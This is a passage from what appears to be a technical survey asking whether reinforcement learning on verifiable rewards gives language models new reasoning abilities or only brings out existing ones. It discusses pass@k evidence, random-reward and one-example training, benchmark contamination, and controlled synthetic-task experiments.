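| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 46.4% | 43.0% | 10 of 173 | 21 of 150 |
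| SimpleQA (facts) | 23.3% | 18.0% | 3 of 332 | 26 of 101 |

The starting model had missed only four questions across MATH500 and AIME 2024 combined, so ProRL could gain at most four there. On SciBench, the model trained with ProRL solved about a quarter of the questions the starting model had missed and failed about a twentieth of those the starting model had solved. Its total still fell, because the starting model had solved far more questions than it had missed.

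SimpleQA has the most headroom but almost no gains, so headroom alone doesn't produce gains. It tests obscure facts, and a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. SimpleQA also accounts for most of the imbalance between gains and losses outside mathematics. Without it, ProRL gained 7.5% of the non-mathematical questions it could have gained and lost 7.7% of those it could have lost.

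It is also unclear how much more this kind of training can achieve. *BroRL* (2025) continued the ProRL run, and the average mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.08, then slipped to 62.02. With 512 answers per problem in each training step, the score reached 62.85. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, a group of 512 answers has a 40% chance of including a correct one, compared with 1.6% for a group of 16, so larger groups should help with hard problems. But a gain of about one point in average accuracy doesn't show that the model solved problems it couldn't solve before.

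### Lucky guesses

Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries and would almost certainly hit it within 8,192. ProRL missed five of the 30 problems at 8,192 tries, so its answers aren't spread evenly over that range, and its wrong answers must repeat a lot. Even so, a correct final number after hundreds of failures is poor evidence that a model can solve the problem.

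Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models catch up on pass@k because some of their correct answers come from flawed reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a sample only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before it, are correct. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge each one several times. They confirmed some of its verdicts on difficult problems themselves.

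On ordinary pass@k, the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, again caught up with the trained model, DAPO-Qwen-32B. On CoT-Pass@K, however, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

On MATH-500 and AMC23, the trained model showed little improvement because the base model already solved the problems properly within a few tries. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its training problems, which were all mathematics with whole-number answers. The evidence for better reasoning therefore comes from the two hardest of the five benchmarks.

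They also offer a theoretical argument. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β, and let s be the share of samples with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage of a sound solution is

(1 − s)(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive, so rewarding answers alone also favours sound reasoning. The derivation assumes that the group contains both right and wrong answers. It can explain why a model reasons better on problems it sometimes solves, but it has nothing to say about problems it never solves.

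When Wen and colleagues reproduced the DAPO training, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked some solutions by hand. Among GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had a sound solution for five of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but the base model did not appear to rely on luck more than the trained model did.

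Coding benchmarks are a better check because a program is unlikely to pass all of a problem's tests by accident, and the curves crossed on those benchmarks too. One apparent exception is AceReason-Nemotron. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers found that it kept its advantage over its starting model on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v6 with up to 1,024 tries. But when Wu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter version 2,048 tries, it solved 63.4% of the problems and its starting model solved 64.1%.

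Guessing probably inflates the base model's score on AIME, but it can't explain the whole pattern. CoT-Pass@K requires the reasoning to be complete, so a base model that skips obvious steps may fail even if it could have written them out. Some of the lasting gap may therefore reflect a change in style.

### Training aimed at the unsolved problems

Two studies from 2026 changed which problems the model learns from. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the formula for pass@k. A small increase in a problem's success rate p raises its pass@k at the rate

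k(1 − p)^(k−1).

For k = 256 this is practically zero at p = 1/8. Once a model has solved a problem in one of eight attempts, they argue, more training on that problem can't improve its pass@256 but can still make the model's answers less varied. This is slightly too strong, because one success in eight can be luck. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% on a problem will solve it at least once in eight attempts about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 on that problem is only 72%.

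Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. Over the last 15 passes, its average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

The remedy gives most weight to problems the model has not yet solved. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, but the remedy gives each wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes the model less likely to produce it again. The table compares pass@256 after standard REINFORCE training and after training with the new weights. REINFORCE is a simpler algorithm than GRPO.

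| Test | Base model | Standard training | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The new weights prevented nearly all the losses. This is good evidence that the losses come from the choice of training problems and are not an unavoidable effect of reinforcement learning. The evidence for new abilities is weaker, because the score barely moved from the base model's on three of the tests, and the rise on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found a similar pattern with another method, whose advantage came mostly from problems that the model did not lose the ability to solve. The paper recommends that researchers publish the distribution of the base model's success rates and the number of problems lost in training,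 along with the final score.

Cai and colleagues' curriculum adds a teacher's worked solutions for a few problems near the limit of what the model can solve. The average gain is 9.8 points at 256 tries, but gains vary by model and test. Each cell gives pass@256 for the model at the start, after ordinary RLVR, and after the curriculum.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
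| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7 / 50.0 / 60.0 | 53.3 / 53.3 / 63.3 | 95.4 / 95.6 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 / 26.7 / 52.2 | 26.7 / 26.7 / 45.6 | 94.1 / 92.4 / 95.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3 / 36.7 / 50.0 | 12.2 / 36.7 / 33.3 | 91.7 / 96.4 / 94.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3 / 36.7 / 60.0 | 20.0 / 10.0 / 20.0 | 73.6 / 55.4 / 88.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7 / 13.3 / 20.0 | 10.0 / 13.3 / 16.7 | 78.2 / 84.2 / 85.6 |

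The curriculum added at most about three points on tests where the starting model already solved more than 90% of the problems. Most of its large gains were on tests where the starting model had solved about half or fewer. Ordinary RLVR's average change of −0.5 points combines heavy losses for Llama with large gains for Qwen3-8B, which improved more on AIME 2025 with ordinary RLVR than with the curriculum.

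Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved 16.7% of AIME 2024 in 256 tries, yet Wen and colleagues relied on it to judge solutions to the same competition. The model writes very long answers, and the paper does not report a limit on answer length. If the test cut off many answers, training on shorter solutions with a clearly marked result would raise the score without teaching the model any new mathematics.

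The count of individual problems also has errors. Cai and colleagues state that, with the curriculum, models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they count 86 initial failures, but the percentages in the table imply 53. The study makes it plausible that a little outside help extends what a model can solve, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

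### What the starting model had already learned

Many of these comparisons start from a model that has already had some post-training. ProRL started from a model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, one of the coding models started from a similar model, and the other from an instruction-tuned model. When such a starting model catches up with its reinforcement-trained version at large k, it already had the ability before reinforcement learning, but it may have gained that ability from earlier post-training.

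Models released as "base" have often been through mid-training, a late phase of pre-training on selected material that can include worked problems and instructions. A model trained on thousands of competition problems in this phase will have a high pass@k on the next competition, and RLVR will then seem to add little. If the developer had done this training later, the resulting ability would have counted as a product of post-training.

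Outsiders usually can't check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's problems, because most developers don't publish their training data. Wen and colleagues say they can't tell whether Qwen2.5-32B can solve MATH-500 problems easily or has memorized them. A recent test such as AIME 2025 rules out memorization of the exact problems, but not training on similar ones.

### Harder tests and new theorems

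By late 2025, the standard mathematics benchmarks had almost no problems left that were useful for this purpose. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) reports that many open base models solve almost all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 tries. It offers a replacement set of 181 problems, each of which at least one open base model with up to 8 billion parameters failed to solve in 1,024 tries. Every model tested failed on the same 41 of these problems.

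Keeping only problems that the model failed in all 1,024 tries before post-training reverses the usual selection and produces the opposite error. The model's score starts at zero, so the benchmark can't show losses. Some improvement will also come from regression to the mean. A problem with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 36% chance of passing the filter, and the same model then has a 64% chance of solving it in another 1,024 tries without any post-training.

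Other recent work still selects tasks of intermediate difficulty. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses puzzles that the starting model solves sometimes but not always, and leaves out one that it already solved 80% of the time. This is sensible for studying how training changes the quality of reasoning, but the results don't extend to puzzles the model can't solve at all.

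In late 2026, the leading systems went far beyond competition problems by proving theorems that had been open for decades. They can't have copied the finished proofs from their training data, so it is very hard to maintain that they only repeat what they have read. But the proofs don't show which stage of training gave the systems the ability to find them. To learn that, researchers would need to test the same model before post-training, with the same tools, guidance and computing time.

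Asking the base model for the whole proof would also be inconclusive, because the model could fail even if it can do every step. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If post-training raised the rate to 99% per step, the model would succeed more than a third of the time. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the five-step problem of Wang and colleagues. A more informative test would give the base model each lemma separately, with the earlier ones already proved, and record which ones it never proves.

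## The same training method on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Another way to look for unlocking is to apply the same training method to tasks the base model already does well and tasks it does poorly. If the method works only on tasks the model already does well, it is probably unlocking existing abilities. Interest in this comparison grew after three 2025 results suggested that reinforcement learning needs almost no information about which answers are right.

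### Random rewards, one example and only wrong answers

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with worse and worse ones. Correct rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 percentage points, from 49.4%. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong answer key raised it by 24.1 points. Giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random still raised it by 21.4 points.

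Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something already in the model. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right and 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, about 95% of its answers contained code. If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, this switch alone would have raised the score to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the gain. Making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%.

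Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can favour common habits because of clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of answers, and clipping stops it from pushing a token's probability further in one direction once that probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20%. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards would cancel out on average. But a token that starts at 90% reaches its lower limit at 72%, while its upper limit would be 108%, which is impossible to reach. Clipping can therefore block only downward pushes on that token, which tends to become even more common. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the gain disappeared, though some runs still rose or fell by chance.

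*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gain to the model's strength instead, since random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers when the model is usually right. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

The second result comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, in which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. The model wrote 1,024 answers to that problem at every training step. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same accuracy it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

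One of the problems that worked well asks what wind speed would put a certain pressure on a sail. The base model could already nearly solve it, giving the correct answer, 12.7, in 57.8% of samples. The answer key contained a rounding error, so training rewarded 12.8, which the base model gave in 6.3% of samples. Wang and colleagues also tried other answer keys.

| Answer that earned the reward | MATH500 after training |
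|---|---|
| 12.8 (original key) | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (correct) | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0% |
| 929725 (wrong, and the model practically never gives it) | 64.4% |

With the last key, the model had almost no chance of a reward, yet it still made nearly three quarters of the original gain. The training also included an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output whether or not it is correct, and this bonus alone brought the model to 63.4%. Part of the improvement was in format. Before training, the model answered one test problem by repeating the word "Highlight" without ever giving a final answer. Wang and colleagues say that fixing such failures also accounts for a large part of the gain from the full dataset, although the sail problem brought some improvement beyond format. A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on one mathematics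 problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, subjects the model could hardly have learned from that problem.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models only to avoid their own wrong answers, discarding the correct ones. This improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@k at every k they tested, up to 256. Training only on correct answers raised pass@1, but the trained model fell behind its base model when both had more than eight tries.

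When training makes a wrong token less likely, it pushes up every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. A token at 30% is pushed up 300 times as much as one at 0.1%. Learning from mistakes alone should therefore work well if the model's next-best guess is usually good.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode off. The model scored 94.5% on MATH with the mode on, so it clearly had the ability. With the mode off, training on wrong answers raised the score to 94.0%, while training on correct answers did not improve it, which shows that a method can fail to bring out an ability the model has.

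Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models doing mathematics. Shao and colleagues found that random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. Wang and colleagues found that training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH500. This beat the 43.2% from training on the full dataset, but only because neither helped much.

### Two models and eleven tests

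In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu and colleagues asked whether these results depend on how familiar the model is with the task rather than on Qwen or mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, on one set of mathematics problems and one set of logic puzzles. They then tested the models on three mathematics benchmarks and eight sets of logic tasks.

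They measured familiarity by pass@k before training. By this measure, mathematics was familiar to Qwen but not to Llama. The Operation and Counterfactual parts of KOR-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks designed to depend little on prior knowledge, were familiar to both models. The other logic tasks were familiar to neither. Each cell in the table gives accuracy before training, after training with correct rewards, and after training with random rewards.

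| Test | Familiar to | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen | 40.8 / 71.0 / 57.5 | 32.5 / 38.6 / 26.8 |
| KOR-Bench Operation | both | 27.2 / 82.4 / 53.6 | 60.4 / 76.0 / 69.2 |
| KOR-Bench Counterfactual | both | 17.2 / 79.6 / 30.8 | 86.4 / 88.8 / 87.2 |
| SynLogic | neither | 1.5 / 42.6 / 10.2 | 0.8 / 21.0 / 0.0 |
| KOR-Bench puzzles | neither | 0.8 / 16.8 / 1.2 | 2.0 / 15.6 / 0.8 |
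| BBH (multi-step reasoning) | neither | 45.2 / 62.7 / 32.7 | 38.6 / 49.1 / 32.1 |

Correct rewards helped in every case. On MATH500, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 16.7 points, more than half of the 30.2-point gain from correct rewards. On the KOR-Bench puzzles, random rewards raised it by 0.4 points and correct rewards by 16.0. Someone who tested only Qwen on mathematics would greatly underestimate how much the correctness of the reward matters.

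Training on a single problem had a similar effect, bringing Qwen to 65.2% on MATH500 but leaving it at 0.8% on SynLogic. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on a logic puzzle it could sometimes solve, it soon mastered that puzzle and improved on others of the same type, but not on other types.

Training only on wrong answers brought Qwen to 68.7% on MATH500, close to the 71.0% from full training, but left the SynLogic score at 1.5%. Training only on correct answers raised the SynLogic score to 24.8%. This fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation that steering a model away from one mistake mainly leads it to another if most of its alternatives are also wrong.

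Qwen scored 69.4% on MATH500 and 2.8% on SynLogic after training with majority voting, which uses the model's most common answer in place of the answer key. That answer is a good substitute only if it is usually right.

The division between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is less clear than Wu and colleagues suggest. Random rewards gave Qwen 22% of the gain from correct rewards on Counterfactual, a familiar task, and 21% on SynLogic, an unfamiliar one. Mathematics counts as unfamiliar to Llama, but training on wrong answers alone gave it 4.4 of the 6.1 points that full training added on MATH500. Llama's results on Counterfactual, its most familiar task, are weak evidence either way, because it started at 86.4% and even correct rewards added only 2.4 points.

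One result in the paper is hard to explain. Qwen never solved the logic puzzle that the selection procedure picked for one-example training, so its reward stayed at zero for all 300 steps and the algorithm had nothing to learn from. Yet Wu and colleagues report that this training raised its score on Operation from 27.2% to 69.2%. Perhaps the two scores come from different test conditions, or something other than the reward changed the model. Until someone explains this result, Qwen's smaller gain on Operation with random rewards is doubtful evidence for their hypothesis.

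### Leaked test problems

A rival explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems in pre-training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the rest for 3.8% of the problems and correctly answered 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after Qwen was released, Qwen reproduced the rest for none of the problems and correctly answered 2%.

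These numbers leave little doubt that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's training data. To test whether the leak explains the gains from random rewards, the same researchers generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. The researchers concluded that strong mathematical ability could not explain the earlier gains from random rewards.

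That conclusion goes too far, because the new problems were also much harder. They took five or ten steps, and their answers often ran to many decimal places. The researchers had to give partial credit for close answers because the model so rarely got one exactly right. Random rewards could have failed because the problems were new or because the model was bad at them. The small, unstable gains on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

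Two editions of the AIME competition make a fairer comparison. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the 2024 problems and none from 2025. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised the 2024 score by 10.2 points, while the various weak and wrong rewards changed the 2025 score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. These results support the leak explanation, but not conclusively, because each edition has only 30 problems and the model started at different scores in Wang and colleagues' tests, about 12% on 2024 and 7% on 2025.

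The KOR-Bench results are evidence that the leak doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards. Neither model could complete any Operation or Counterfactual problem word for word, even when given the first 80% of it. Random rewards still improved Llama on Operation by 8.8 points and Qwen by 26.4, though the Qwen figure is doubtful. The completion test would miss a leak of reworded problems, but it did detect the leak of MATH-500.

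A leak alone does not explain the gains, because a model that had memorised the answers should have scored well before training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) raises this problem and looks for a mechanism by which training switches Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to recall. *Reasoning or Memorization?* offers a simpler partial answer. Qwen's base models scored far lower on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning was a return to the score it could already reach without the template.

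Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the same base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since that baseline requires no training. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends a training run with spurious rewards as a control. If a new method does no better than random rewards, its success is poor evidence that the model learned from the new signal.

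### What else differs between familiar and unfamiliar tasks

*Mirage or Method?* still has a stronger design than a study of one model on one kind of task. For each way of training on logic puzzles, Wu and colleagues produced a single version of a model and ran it on all the logic tests, so differences in its results across those tests can't come from differences in training. Comparing two models on the same test also shows that question difficulty alone does not determine the result.

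But familiarity wasn't randomly assigned, and the familiar and unfamiliar tests also differ in the form of their answers, how easily a model can guess them, and how closely the tests resemble the training problems. Logic training used puzzles from SynLogic, so the gain on SynLogic measures learning on similar puzzles, while a gain on Operation measures transfer to another kind of task. The comparison doesn't establish whether a model has to be familiar with the training problems, the test problems, or both.

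Comparing only two models also cannot isolate the effect of familiarity. Qwen and Llama had different pre-training data, and only Llama had been instruction-tuned. Either of these differences could also contribute to a gap between them on mathematics.

Wu and colleagues measure familiarity by pass@k but give no cut-off. First-try accuracy would have ordered the tasks differently, since Qwen started at 45.2% on BBH, which counts as unfamiliar, and at 17.2% on Counterfactual, which counts as familiar. Pass@k can be the better guide, but lucky guesses inflate it on questions with few possible answers.

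### One model at different points in its training

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by comparing a model with earlier versions of itself. They took checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from pre-training and mid-training and gave each the same reinforcement learning, with either correct or random rewards. They generated new arithmetic word problems, so the model can't have memorised the exact questions.

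After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards improved the model's score by more than half a point on average. At the end of pre-training, after 3.9 trillion tokens, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards then added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. After the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points.

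This supports the view that a method's effects depend on what the model has already learned. It also shows how unreliable a single run with random rewards can be. Four of the eight runs at that mid-training checkpoint reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four hardly improved on average. Wu and colleagues report only one score for each combination of model, reward and test, and another run might have given a quite different score.

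The effect also did not grow steadily as training went on. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Greater familiarity seems to make large gains from random rewards possible but not reliable.

First-try accuracy again did not reliably predict how well a checkpoint would do after training with correct rewards. Two checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the problems on the first try reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. Results also depended on the task: with correct rewards, the checkpoint taken after 462 billion tokens reached 97.5% on questions that required looking up invented facts, but only 8.5% on arithmetic.

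Mao and colleagues also tested the idea that random rewards work because stronger models write better answers. They trained the checkpoint from the end of pre-training and the one from early mid-training on the same answers, with the same random rewards. The earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points from its own answers and 2.9 from the later checkpoint's. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 points from the earlier checkpoint's answers and 13.7 from its own. The gains seem to depend on both the quality of the answers and the model being trained.

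In one experiment, random tokens replaced the text of every training question, leaving only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. One of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the prompts contained no instruction either, no run scored above 23%. The model evidently needed a cue to do mathematics, but not an actual problem. However, 68.5% is the result of the best run, and picking that run requires the correct answers, so the average over all runs is the fairer measure of what random rewards achieve.

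*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay et al., 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in a simplified environment, where success depended on whether the base model already assigned enough probability to the desired behaviour.

Comparing checkpoints of one model removes differences in architecture and size, but familiarity is still confounded with other changes. Mid-training changes a model's knowledge, formatting habits and confidence together, and the mid-training data may include problems much like the generated ones. Mao and colleagues also leave pass@k to future work, so their results don't show how many of the problems a checkpoint could already solve with more tries. To separate familiarity from these other changes, researchers would have to choose which skills a model practises before post-training.

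## Experiments in which the training history is known

Researchers can control what a model practises before reinforcement learning (RL) by inventing the task. They make up functions, puzzles or symbols that appear nowhere on the internet, teach the model some of the skills involved, and then apply RL. If the model later solves problems that need a skill it wasn't taught, it can't have remembered the solution from a web page.

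In two of the studies below, the researchers trained a small model from scratch and know every example it saw. In most of the others, they started from a public model such as Llama or Qwen and know only that the particular task was new to it. Its earlier training may still have covered the general skill behind the task, such as following nested function calls in a program.

### Combining string functions

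In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. They used 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by sorting the letters or removing the vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. A Level 1 problem applies one function to a string, and the model has to predict the result without writing code. A Level 2 problem applies one function to the output of another, as in func_2(func_16(x)), and the levels continue up to 8.

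Training had two stages. First, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved Level 1 problems with the function's definition in the prompt. The researchers kept its correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples. Training a model on its own correct answers in this way is called rejection fine-tuning. Without the definitions, the model had to memorise what each function name meant.

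For the second stage, the researchers split the functions into two sets. They trained copies of the model on problems from one set and tested them on combinations from the other. Every copy had learned all 25 functions individually, but none had been trained to combine the functions used in the test. The RL reward was 1 for the correct string and 0 for anything else.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy at Level 2 | Accuracy at Level 3 |
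|---|---|---|
| RL on Level 1 | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on Level 2 | 15% | never above 2.6% |
| RL on Level 2 | 64% | 27% |

Another copy, trained with RL on a mixture of Levels 1 and 2, did about as well as the one trained on Level 2 alone. During training, the scores of these two copies rose from about 5% to around 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4, although neither copy was trained on problems with more than two functions at once.

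Occasional slips can't explain why the copy trained on single functions did so badly. It got about 90% of Level 1 problems right. If it had applied the functions one after another with that accuracy, it would have solved about 81% of Level 2 problems and 73% of Level 3 problems.

Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the answers to Level 3 problems by type of error. Without RL on pairs, more than half of the answers dealt with only one function, and more than 35% misread how the functions were nested. After RL on pairs, no answer ignored the nesting, and most failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

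These errors also suggest a less impressive explanation. The first stage fine-tuned the model on more than 100,000 solutions that each applied exactly one function, which may have taught it to stop after one. Llama's original training data presumably included a lot of code with nested calls, so RL on pairs may have worked partly by removing a tendency that the first stage created. One could check this by giving the original Llama the definitions of three functions and measuring how often it works out the nested result.

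What the model learned from RL on pairs of string functions also helped it with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs raised it to 35%. A model that had practised string pairs but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

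### The "reranking illusion"

At Levels 1 and 2, the copy trained on both levels was ahead of the first-stage model on the first try, but its lead shrank as the number of tries increased. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on mathematics benchmarks. At Level 5, the lead grew from 4 points at pass@1 to about 25 points at pass@1024.

Yuan and colleagues use these results to explain what they call the "reranking illusion". Some researchers hold that RL only reranks a model's answers, making it more likely to give good ones it could already produce. On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems, the average score can seem to support this view even if the model has learned something new on the hard ones. If 90% of the problems were from Levels 1 and 2 and 10% were from Level 5, the 25-point gain on Level 5 would add only 2.5 points to the average.

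The researchers suspect that earlier studies found no new abilities because they trained and tested on problems that the base model could already solve with enough tries. This task selection bias appears here within a single pair of models, because a researcher who tested only Levels 1 and 2 would reach the opposite conclusion from one who tested only Level 5.

But a widening gap doesn't prove that an ability is new. Suppose training raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.01% to 0.1%. The gap between the original and trained models is 0.09 percentage points with one try and 54 points with 1,024 tries, yet with 100,000 tries both models almost always succeed. Ordinary reweighting can easily produce a tenfold increase, so the Level 5 curves might also meet beyond the range of the test.

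The comparison with RL on single functions is better evidence, because that training used the same algorithm but hardly changed the curve at Level 5. The formula for reweighting answers to one prompt also can't explain the gain, because the test problems were not in the training set. Something the model learned on one set of functions must have carried over to the other.

### Puzzles the model never solved

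In the string experiment, the model could solve some pairs from the start, so RL had successes to reinforce. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where the model had no successes at the start. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which robots carry strips of coloured tape through a factory. Some machines remove the first colour from a robot's tape and use it to choose the robot's route, and others add a colour to the end. The researchers invented a text language for describing these factories, so no model can have read solutions written in it.

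In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to design factories that accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. It scored 0% at pass@128. If this means it failed all 128 attempts on each of the 100 test problems, its average success rate was below about one in 4,300, with 95% confidence. Ordinary GRPO made no progress.

The researchers then rewarded each factory for the share of test cases it passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but almost no factory passed every test. They continued training from that point, again rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the answers were correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved every test problem. Sun and colleagues call this "grokking", a term for sudden generalisation after a long period with little visible progress.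 They saw the same pattern with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family.

The long wait is not surprising. Each training step used 768 answers, 16 for each of 48 problems. At a success rate of 0.01%, that gives about one correct answer every 13 steps, or about 35 in 450 steps. The sudden jump probably happened because the problems are so alike. A design that detects one sequence of colours needs only small changes to detect another, so each success makes further successes more likely.

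Partial credit gives the model extra information, but it does not give away the answer. With 20 test cases, a score can take 21 values and carry up to 4.4 bits, while a reward that is almost always zero carries almost no information. However, the score never shows the model a working factory. A factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which the robot should be rejected, so a model can earn some partial credit while still far from a solution.

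The researchers got nearly the same result as with partial credit by training the model first on simple puzzles, then on puzzles about matching patterns in the tape, and finally on the target puzzles. The intermediate puzzles had to be relevant to the target puzzles. When the researchers replaced the pattern puzzles with equally hard ones that treat the colours as binary digits, the model's success rate stayed low.

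Any new ability needs information from somewhere, so the model's having had help doesn't mean that it had the ability all along. But the objection does limit the conclusion about RL. The experiment shows that post-training can instil an ability, but a bare right-or-wrong reward was not enough to do so. Partial credit was also not enough on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where it raised the partial score a little but the model never produced a complete solution.

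Some of the failures at the start may have been syntax errors in the unfamiliar language, much as the starting model in the ProRL comparison lost points for the form of its answers. Such errors probably don't explain the long plateau, though, because by then the model was writing factories that passed some of the tests.

### Just beyond what pre-training covered

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained their own models, so they knew what the pre-training data contained. The models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic word problems. Each problem had a set number of operations and a story, such as counting animals in a zoo. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

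The pre-training problems took 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied GRPO to problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

| Test problems | Base model at pass@128 | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations (covered in pre-training) | close to 100% | pass@1 rose, pass@128 did not, whatever the training range |
| 11–14 operations (just beyond) | some successes | pass@128 rose after training on 11–14 operations |
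| 15–20 operations (well beyond) | almost none | pass@128 rose after training on 11–14 operations |

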